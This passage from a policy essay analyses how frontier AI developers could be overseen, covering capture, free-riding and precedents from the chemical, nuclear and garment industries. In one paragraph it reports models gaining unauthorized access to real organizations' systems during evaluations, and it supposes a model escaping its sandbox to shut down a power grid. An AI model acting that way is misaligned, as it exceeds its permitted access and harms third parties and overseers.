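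李 reports that some people in the industry fear it would, above all for developers of open models. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* made a similar point about the Hassabis plan. The three companies already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a heavy certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Nolan found that smaller laboratories feared customers would prefer closed models with government approval.

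A fixed certification cost weighs more heavily on small companies. If certification costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million pays 20%. A test's design can also favor closed models. If the test gives credit for filters on the developer's servers, an open model can't earn that credit, because users run it on their own servers.

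The companies' main reply is that the rules would apply only to the most dangerous models. According to Tech Trenches, Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that licensing should start above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". The Hassabis plan's thresholds follow the same idea. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI partly supports, goes further. According to Amuse on X, it would require continuing assessment by a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

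A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it could also exempt a company with 50 employees whose model helps people build weapons. It would be better to require the same test for every model above a danger threshold and scale the fee to the developer's revenue. Small developers would then have less reason to complain about the cost, though they could still object to a threshold that their competitors had set.

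Supporters of self-regulation also point out that the industry already has much influence. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that every regulatory scheme faces capture, and that a supervised industry body would replace opaque lobbying with a formal process in which government and outsiders have a role. It adds that industry funding would let the body pay staff market wages. This is a good argument for a body with a public supervisor, but the Standards Authority wouldn't have one. Companies that join such a body can also keep lobbying.

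Huijts concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that European competition law may allow companies to discuss common safety standards as long as they don't impede market entry or expansion. The founders could make a charge that they are doing so much less convincing by giving smaller developers votes before choosing the first benchmarks. In Stigler's theory, though, companies already in the market would rather keep the votes to themselves.

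### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose tripartism, which adds a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and company. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. If the regulator made a bad deal, the group would know about it and could act.

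American workplace safety law has a limited version of this. A workers' representative may accompany the inspector around the site, and workers can demand an inspection if they see a serious danger. In 1991, the economist David Weil found that unionized factories had more inspections and higher penalties than similar factories without unions. A union can protect workers who complain and pay someone to learn the rules, so these rights probably work better when an organization helps workers use them.

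A third party makes capture more expensive. Suppose an early release is worth $50 million to a developer, and winning over the regulator would cost it $30 million in jobs, favors and legal fees. If winning over a public interest group costs another $5 million, the total is $35 million and capture is still profitable. But if five such groups can each act on the same information, and each costs $5 million to win over, the total rises to $55 million, more than the release is worth. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a similar effect when they call for groups to compete for the third-party role, so that a company that wins over one group has to worry about the next.

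More groups also mean more false alarms. If each of five groups has a 0.1 probability of halting a safe release, the probability that at least one does so is 0.41, by the same calculation as for the five verifiers. Ayres and Braithwaite recognize that a zealous group could ruin useful cooperation between a regulator and a company. In frontier AI, such a group should probably have the right to force a public explanation or a quick review, but not to stop a release by itself.

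The third party is most likely to help if it has its own money, understands the evidence, and answers to members who can replace it. It becomes another captured party if it depends on a developer's grants or is afraid of losing its only seat. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's members to see the information too, so that they would notice if their representative became too lenient. Classified findings are a particular problem because she can't show them to the members, who then have to trust her account.

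### Which remedies close which routes

| Route | Remedy | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pooled fees, fixed for several years | Developers can still press together for a smaller pool |
| Choice of verifier | Random assignment and a register of every attempt | Verifiers may share the same blind spots |
| Later jobs | Cooling-off periods and better careers | Fewer experts may apply |
| Information | A legal right of access and repeat tests | Overseers may not know what to ask for |
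| Agenda | Separate funding for those who write standards | They still learn much of what they know from developers |
| Stamina | Pay and travel costs for public interest members, and fewer meetings | These members may come to depend on the money |
| Shared outlook | Published dissents and members from other fields | Outsiders may lack the knowledge to object |

Pooled fees stop a developer from punishing an evaluator that fails its model. They do less about pressure from the whole industry, as FINRA's record suggests. This is another reason to ban industry money in standard-setting, as the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes. Governments or foundations would then have to pay for the standards, which could expose them to the other kinds of capture. Several funders with fixed terms would be safer than one generous funder. The article would also tie developers' funding to access in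 multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers should inform safety standards but not set them alone, and that government should have the final say. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends bringing governments and civil society into a standards process that AI companies had offered to the G7. Mehta would let developers' engineers rotate through the groups that respond to reported dangers, under recusal rules. This seems about right for technical work. An engineer from a competing laboratory might spot a weakness that nobody else would, and she can leave the room when the group discusses her own employer.

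Publishing dissents takes little effort and helps guard against several routes to capture. A member who thinks the body has ignored a risk can put her reasons on record, and journalists can later check whether she was right. Dissents can't help much if she shares everyone else's assumptions, or if her reasons are classified.

Random assignment with pooled fees and repeat measurements has the strongest evidence, and Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. But the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice. By 2010, the agencies had spent almost forty years building businesses that depended on issuers choosing them. AI evaluators have only just started, so California's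 legislators will face fewer established interests if they take up the verifier-assignment proposal in January.

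## Why do members free-ride, and what stops them?

Random assignment and pooled fees can keep an auditor honest about a developer that has agreed to an audit, but they don't stop a developer from refusing to join, or from joining and hiding the model the auditor most needs to see.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If an oversight body makes frontier AI safer, customers worry less and fewer laws are rushed, which benefits every developer, including those that didn't help. Each developer would therefore prefer to let the others do the work. Olson thought small groups had a better chance than large ones, because one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone. He also thought organizations could attract members with benefits reserved for them. In one of his examples,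 American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and their dues paid for lobbying that helped every doctor.

Developers can free-ride on an AI body in at least four ways:

- Staying outside. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.
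- Joining without complying. The developer gets the good name of a member and skips the expensive part.
- Underpaying, either in money or by lending the body its least useful engineers.
- Withholding information. The developer reads everyone else's incident reports and files none of its own.

The body can see immediately who has not joined or has not paid, but it may never learn about a hidden incident or a skipped safeguard.

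### When each developer gains by cheating

Suppose five developers each decide whether to comply with a safety standard. A developer that complies loses 10 points but makes the industry a little safer, which is worth 3 points to each of the five, including itself. If all five comply, each ends up with 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 points, and if nobody complies, each gets 0. But a developer that cheats while the other four comply ends up with 4 × 3 = 12.

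A developer that complies gains 3 and gives up 10, so it loses 7 whatever the others do. All five can work this out, so none complies and each ends up with 0, although each would get 5 if all complied. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Olson's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

An oversight body has to make up the missing 7. Let *s* be a benefit that only compliant developers receive, *F* the penalty for cheating and *q* the probability that the body detects it. Compliance pays when

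*s* + *qF* ≥ 7.

If auditors detect cheating half the time, a benefit of 3 and a penalty of 8 give 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, which is only just enough to deter free-riding. If they catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to rise to 16 to keep the total at 7.

This assumes that cheats never receive the benefit. If developers get it when they join and lose it only if they are caught, a cheat expects to lose 0.5 × (8 + 3) = 5.5, which is less than the 7 it saves. Every developer might then join without complying.

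Four developers could also go ahead without the fifth. Each would get 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, and the fifth would get 12. The four might resent this, but if they stopped complying in protest, each would lose its own 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about any subgroup that already gains by acting alone. If a second developer dropped out, the remaining three would each lose 1, so the arrangement can survive only one free-rider.

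Real developers don't all gain the same amount. If the largest developer has the most to lose from an industry scandal and values its own compliance at 11, it will comply whatever the others do. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that Du Pont was in roughly this position in the chemical industry.

### When safety depends on the least careful developer

For some risks, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. If one company's model escapes its sandbox and shuts down a power grid, precautions at four other companies don't help the people who lost electricity, and the public may blame the whole industry. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this kind of shared protection to the sea walls around an island, which protect it only as well as their lowest section does.

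Suppose compliance still costs 10, but each developer gains 15 if all five comply and nothing otherwise. A developer that expects the other four to comply will get 5 by complying and 0 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat. But if one of the others cheats, everyone who complied loses 10. The two stable outcomes are therefore that everyone complies or that no one does.

Members mainly need assurance that the others will comply. If a developer believes that each of the other four will comply independently with probability *r*, its expected payoff from complying is 15*r*⁴ − 10, which is positive only if *r* is above about 0.90. With nine other developers, the threshold rises to about 0.96. Audits that all members trust could provide this assurance without punishing anyone. Penalties also help. With four other developers, an expected penalty of 4 for cheating lowers the threshold to about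 0.80.

One outsider that refuses to comply can undo the whole arrangement, because the other four can then never get their benefit of 15. The outsider might not be free-riding. A developer that values the shared safety at 8 instead of 15 won't give up 10 for it, however much it trusts the others. An audit can't resolve this disagreement about values, but a reward or expected penalty worth more than 2 would change the developer's decision.

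It is unclear whether frontier AI developers face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others, and that one pausing alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. That sounds like an assurance problem. But a developer that kept going while its rivals paused might take their customers, which makes cheating attractive even when everyone else complies, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

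Several chief executives have publicly supported a slower pace, but that doesn't settle the question. A developer that planned to cheat in the first game would also praise restraint, since it would gain 3 from every rival it persuaded. Judging by the incentives, I think containment is closer to the second game and the pace of development is closer to the first, so an oversight body would need both trusted audits and penalties.

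### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust chemical companies in general, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt.

The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no specific targets for cutting pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. When King and Lenox wrote their 2000 study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

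King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between the companies or plants.

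The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even though the program apparently hadn't made their own emissions fall faster. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful companies harder for outsiders to tell from careless ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry set up the program. Together, the two studies suggest that such a program can repair an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner.

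Later research complicates this. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants, though a second method put the reduction at only 0.66.

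One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while a slow release mostly hurts the neighbors. If so, developers might follow an AI code that has no penalties when it helps them avoid harm to themselves, such as the theft of a model, but they would have less reason to follow it when the harm fell on others.

The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Either study could have missed a small effect. But certifiers were checking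 management systems, which a plant can keep in good order without reducing its pollution.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that sulfur oxide emissions intensity has fallen 39% since 2017. Crediting the program for such figures would require a comparison with non-members. The White House accord resembles the later version of Responsible Care because it adds outside auditors to promises that carry no penalties of their own.

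### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities faced a similar loss of trust after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. By December, the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

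*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from the position of U.S. nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. Another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them, so even the best-run utility depended on the worst. Since INPO began, every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it.

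INPO regularly inspects each plant with teams that include people who do the same jobs at other utilities. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says the industry supplied more than 600 of these temporary inspectors in 2006. The teams measure the plant against standards that often go beyond the law, and INPO gives it a numerical rating. The temporary inspectors also take ideas back to their own utilities. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) says INPO still borrows people from its members, with about 60 on loan and a staff of 300.

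The ratings matter because other executives see them. Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives each plant's name and score. An executive at the bottom of the list was embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion he probably cared about most, and those peers had a strong reason to press him to improve.

If a utility still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, it can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer can read INPO's inspection reports to look for problems that affect whether it should insure a plant. In 2007, INPO said it had never needed to suspend a member.

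The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down, backs up INPO's peer pressure. King and Lenox cite Rees's phrase for this role, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had spent years criticizing the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much success. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money every day.

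The industry improved a great deal. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's figures, however, and there were no American operators outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to improve, since a plant earns more when it runs for more of the year. Rees gives a persuasive account of how INPO changed utilities' behavior, but nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

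In 2007, INPO's board consisted of 14 utility executives, and outsiders could only advise them, so it isn't a multi-stakeholder body either. Members keep inspection reports confidential, which probably encourages candor but prevents the public from checking the reports. INPO is good evidence that competitors can discipline each other, but much weaker evidence on whether people with different values can do so.

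### What frontier AI lacks

| Feature | Nuclear power under INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | 27 in 2007 | Perhaps six or seven |
| Shared reputation | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Growing since July, though customers can still tell developers apart |
| Peer inspection | At every plant | Proposed by Elon Musk |
| Ratings in front of rivals | Shown to all the chief executives | None, though outside groups publish grades |
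| Insurance tied to membership | Yes | No |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Some powers in the EU; no dedicated American regulator |
| Limited competition | Yes, especially in the early years | No |

The last row may be the hardest to change. Most utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by teaching another company to run its reactor better. Anthropic could lose customers if one of its engineers improved OpenAI's training methods. But INPO reports that utilities continued to share safety information after they began to compete in some markets. AI developers might also share information about containment failures and attacks, since it teaches a rival little about how to build a better product.

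Other industries have tried to copy INPO. *Safety is not proprietary*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, recommended a similar institute for oil companies after the 2010 spill. The institute would be independent of the industry's main trade association, whose lobbying had compromised its work on safety standards. INPO doesn't campaign for nuclear power. The founders of the Standards Authority lobby on AI law, but they could at least keep that work out of the authority.

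### Have AI developers kept their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

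The companies did best where disclosure also helped them. All 16 described what their models could do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. (The paper's average for that commitment is 17% in one place and 22.9% in another.)

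A company could score low without breaking a promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish evidence, and describing its defenses publicly could help a thief. Some of the high scores are equally uninformative, since companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labeling them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. This looks better than Responsible Care, which the dirtier companies joined. But the companies most interested in safety, or with the most staff to write about it, may have been more likely to join the Forum. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar about early signatories, who also scored higher.

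In a second set of promises, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. About a dozen of the 20 eventual signatories had done so by later in 2025. In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model publicly available some weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google denied this. The dispute was partly over whether an "experimental" version counted as a release.

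The assessments from 2026 are less systematic but mostly more worrying. Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six he rated. The Future of Life Institute found that four large developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which is more serious than a missing document. In the first game, a developer that can rewrite a promise when it becomes burdensome faces almost no penalty.

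Some incidents that year went unreported at first because developers hadn't recognized them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its importance until an audit in July. A duty to report known incidents should therefore come with a duty to search for them, because otherwise the developers that search least will appear to have the fewest incidents.

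### Developers that stay outside

Meta has signed the White House accord but hasn't joined the Standards Authority, and it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. That could be free-riding, since Meta would gain customers if its rivals delayed their models. Meta may also believe the rules are harmful, or be reluctant to accept rules that three competitors wrote. Offering it a vote and an equal part in choosing the benchmarks would help show which. If Meta still refused to join, reluctance to accept its competitors' rules would be a much less likely explanation.

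Developers of open-weight models pose a harder problem because an attacker can choose the least protected model available. Four companies may block requests for help with a pathogen, but this achieves little if a fifth has published an equally capable model without safeguards. This is close to the second game, but if the unprotected model arrives six months later, hospitals and software companies have that time to prepare. The other four companies still gain by complying if the delay is worth more than 10 to each of them.

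These developers also cannot follow some rules, such as a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, but they can still test a model before release or remove dangerous material from its training data. A body that offered them a standard based on these steps would at least learn which developers were willing to comply.

Chinese companies are outside the American bodies for political as well as commercial reasons. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did sign safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. But neither country's developers have much reason to trust audits that the other country's government could influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note Dario Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. An outsider can therefore make members less willing to hold back, even before it has done anything dangerous.

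The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, so a country that stayed out could lose access to members' markets. An AI agreement could apply its rules to every model that companies sell or host in member countries, wherever the developer is based. This would work fairly well for commercial services but poorly for model weights, which anyone can copy across a border.

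### Governments and campaigners free-ride too

A government can wait for the United States or Britain to test a model and then use the results. Waiting does no harm if the testers have already done the work, but every government might wait, and then no one would test the model.

Suppose a test costs 1, its result is worth 5 to each government, and each decides without knowing what the others will do. If the governments are equally willing to wait, theory predicts that with two of them, each runs the test with probability 0.8, leaving a 4% chance that nobody does. With ten governments, more countries would benefit from the test, but each runs it with probability of about 0.16, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%.

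A rota for testing would solve free-riding more easily than penalties would. The government AI safety institutes that formed an international network in 2024 have run joint tests covering about ten languages, so the tests reflected more than American and British concerns. Countries that can't afford a testing team could contribute translators, incident data or a share of the cost.

Civil society groups also have a reason to free-ride. Each wants someone to read 200 incident reports and attend the tedious meetings, but would prefer that another group do it. A company that buys AI systems may assume that larger customers have checked them. Members don't have to contribute equally, but the oversight body should assign each task to someone and make sure they have enough money to do it.

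### What would make developers join and comply?

Protection from lawsuits appeals most to developers that expect to be sued. Responsible Care may have attracted such companies, since King and Lenox suggest that members could use their membership as evidence that they had not been negligent. An AI body could reduce this problem by making protection depend on compliance instead of membership. It could require an audit by an assigned auditor before granting any protection, and withdraw the protection from a developer that hid a relevant fact.

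Insurance has the advantage that an insurer loses money if it trusts a bad certificate. But a large developer may prefer to bear its own losses, and in late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. No ordinary insurer could pay for the worst disasters, so a government would have to require some cover and decide who paid for the rest.

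Under American nuclear law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A similar rule for five AI developers would give each a financial reason to worry about the others' sandboxes. But if they all paid equal shares, a careless developer would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused beyond its own insurance. It should pay more than the others, and its premium should depend on what inspectors find.

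Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that don't comply. They could do this quickly, often without a new law. Large banks and hospitals could set the same condition, but a developer that sells little to these buyers would have little to lose. Officials might also use contracts to reward loyalty, so the condition should be based on a published standard and an independent audit.

Market access is the strongest incentive, because the right to sell in the United States or the EU is probably worth far more to a large developer than the cost of complying. It also gives companies that never joined a reason to comply. But developers may leave a small country's market instead of complying, and a sales ban doesn't control a model that a company uses only internally.

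Publicity is much weaker, but a developer can adopt it alone, without anyone's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish who can stop a dangerous project, how long they have had that power, whether anyone has used or tested it, and how often people have challenged or stopped decisions. Publishing this would not require a developer to reveal what its models can do or promise to slow down. In the second game, such evidence could give rivals some of the confidence they need. A developer determined to cheat would publish a flattering account, so someone independent has to check what developers publish.

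In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King concludes that effective programs combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO could usually rely on embarrassment because a utility that ignored it risked losing its insurance and facing NRC scrutiny. As things stand, a developer that left the planned Standards Authority would keep its customers, its government contracts and any insurance it had.

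## When has shared oversight between opponents worked?

Opponents rarely keep cooperating when one of them can get what it wants elsewhere. Chris Ansell and Alison Gash reached that conclusion in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* from 137 cases in which public agencies made decisions jointly with companies, campaigners or residents.

### What 137 cases have in common

The two political scientists first planned a statistical test, but the studies they collected used different terms and often left out data needed to compare them. So they built a model from 32 of the studies, then checked and revised it against three more batches of 30, 33 and 42. Toward the end they disagreed about some of the relationships and used the last batch to settle the disagreement.

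The review can't show whether shared decisions work better than ordinary regulation, because very few of the studies measured results such as cleaner water. Most assessed whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached agreement and were satisfied with the process. American cases and disputes over natural resources are also overrepresented.

In their account, mutual dependence matters most. Enemies can cooperate if they need each other, and even people who trust each other may not bother if each can act alone. In Nevada, for example, opponents fought over protecting a desert tortoise. Their negotiations succeeded after a court refused to cancel the tortoise's emergency listing as an endangered species, because those against the listing could no longer hope to win in court.

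A shared body is weaker when its members can get what they want by other means, even if none of them leave. When Ontario tried to make job training and workplace safety policy jointly, companies used informal contacts with senior officials to get around the process. American developers have such contacts too, and an executive who can get a safety order delayed by phoning the president has little reason to compromise with a civil rights group. Ansell and Gash also cite the management scholar Barbara Gray, who argued that parties are unlikely to bind themselves if they expect their power to grow, and a leading AI developer fits that description fairly well.

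Large differences in power or resources let the stronger parties manipulate the process, unless someone deliberately helps the weaker ones take part. Past conflict doesn't rule out cooperation. If the parties depend on each other, a damaging deadlock can even push them to negotiate. Otherwise they need time to build trust, and Ansell and Gash advise people who can't spare that time not to start.

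Parties build trust more easily when they achieve something small early on, such as agreeing on a set of facts. In AI, this could be a shared form for reporting incidents. But small gains may not help when the main goal can't be divided into steps, as might be true of the pace of frontier development.

Two limits matter for AI. Ansell and Gash studied only forums started by a public agency, which would exclude the planned Standards Authority. They also conclude that collaboration is probably a poor choice when an agency must act quickly, although a decision that everyone accepts can save time when people carry it out.

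### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands want cheap garments on time, and unions want better pay and conditions for the people who sew them. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, and managers told workers to come in anyway.

Within weeks, two global union federations and a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the program covered over 1,600 factories.

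Brands and unions each chose three members of the Bangladesh Accord's steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. The committee tried to reach consensus but could decide by majority vote, so neither side could win with only its own three votes. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector but could not interfere with the inspection schedule or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

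Engineers examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The Accord then published the results with a repair plan and deadlines, so anyone could track the repairs. Brands had to agree to prices or other terms that let the factory afford the repairs. If an owner still refused to make the repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from the factory, so it could not move its business from one member to another.

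The unions could also enforce the contract against the brands. Disputes went first to the steering committee. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, accusing them of failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

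When the contract ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. But only around one factory in ten had finished every repair, partly because jobs such as installing fire alarms and strengthening columns took much longer than removing locks from exits.

#### The company-led Alliance

A rival program makes it harder to credit the unions for this. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. It had outside directors and an independent chair, but unions weren't parties to it and couldn't take its members to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs and 428 of the roughly 700 still in the program had fully completed their original plans.

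The Alliance did at least as well as the Accord on those figures, but each program counted its own list of repairs, and a program can raise its percentage by dropping its worst factories. The Alliance suspended 178 factories. Several hundred factories supplied members of both programs, so pressure from each program may have produced some of the other's progress. The two used similar engineering standards, and Alliance members knew that journalists and campaigners would compare them with the brands that had signed the Accord's stricter contract.

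The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other industries and found that conditions in the garment industry improved after the Rana Plaza collapse. Their comparison covers everything that changed after the collapse, including the law, so it can't separate the effects of the two programs either.

The Alliance's record suggests that companies can repair buildings without giving unions a vote, at least while the public is paying attention. The Accord's advantage was that unions could still hold companies to the contract when attention faded. Its commitments also lasted longer. The International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021) continued the binding commitments in Bangladesh and promised to extend the program to other countries. Pakistan now has its own agreement. In Bangladesh, a new council took over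 inspections, safety complaints and public reporting in 2020, with factory owners holding a third of the seats alongside brands and unions. The International Accord says this work continues.

Until then, the factory owners had no vote on the steering committee, although the engineers were inspecting their buildings. The brands were mainly overseeing their suppliers, which made the arrangement easier for them to accept than one in which unions inspected the brands' own head offices. An AI equivalent would put banks, hospitals and other large customers on a committee with public interest groups, and developers, like the factory owners, would be inspected without having a vote.

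### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) asks companies to accept oversight of their conduct. It grew out of a scandal over Yahoo giving the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Internet companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded GNI in 2008 after two years of negotiation. Its principles commit companies to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand that they remove material or hand over information about users. By 2013, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook were members.

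Each of the four groups has seats on the board. A company under review hires an outside assessor accredited by GNI, who examines the company's procedures and a sample of its responses to government demands. The board, including the rights groups, then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped write those principles, resigned in October 2013. That summer, documents from the US National Security Agency had shown that it was collecting data from large internet companies and undermining encryption. US law stopped the companies from telling other GNI members what the government had required of them.

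Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative* quotes a letter in which EFF described the bargain behind GNI's confidential meetings. Human rights experts would tell companies about dangers to vulnerable people, and companies would be frank about how far their systems could protect them. The companies could no longer be this frank. EFF also doubted that any assessor, however independent, would find weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced, so it would no longer lend its name to the assessments.

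EFF acknowledged that many of the companies disliked the secrecy, didn't accuse them of bad faith, and encouraged the groups that stayed. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) supported a call from six companies, four of them its members, for more openness about surveillance. On this issue, companies and campaigners wanted the same thing, and the initiative could speak for both.

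GNI has survived and grown since then, though it has lost other members. One resignation letter, Labowitz and Posner's *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership from the Global Network Initiative* (2016), came from two academics who ran a research center on the same subject. In GNI's early rounds of assessments, its board passed every company. That gives outsiders little reason to trust the results, especially when the assessor may not have seen the most sensitive cases. The companies may still all have deserved to pass, since those willing to be assessed are likely to be among the more careful ones.

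Any AI oversight body that handles classified tests will face the same problem as EFF. If a government finds a dangerous ability in a model and forbids the developer to discuss it, civil society members might approve the developer's safety report without knowing what it left out. A small panel with security clearance would help, but only if it could tell the other members that something was missing. Otherwise, the most credible groups would have the strongest reason to leave.

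### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it would let outsiders overrule some of its decisions about what people may post. The resulting Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians from many countries. They sit as individuals, so the Board is only loosely a multi-stakeholder body, but its task of defending users' rights often conflicts with what the company prefers.

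Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, members have fixed terms and Meta can't take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes. That protects the Board better than an annual fee would, though Meta still decides whether to add more money.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post. Meta has promised to obey these orders and, by the Board's account, has done so. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, either as part of a case or in a policy advisory opinion, which answers a broader question from the company. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* says the company must reply to each recommendation within 60 days but doesn't have to follow it.

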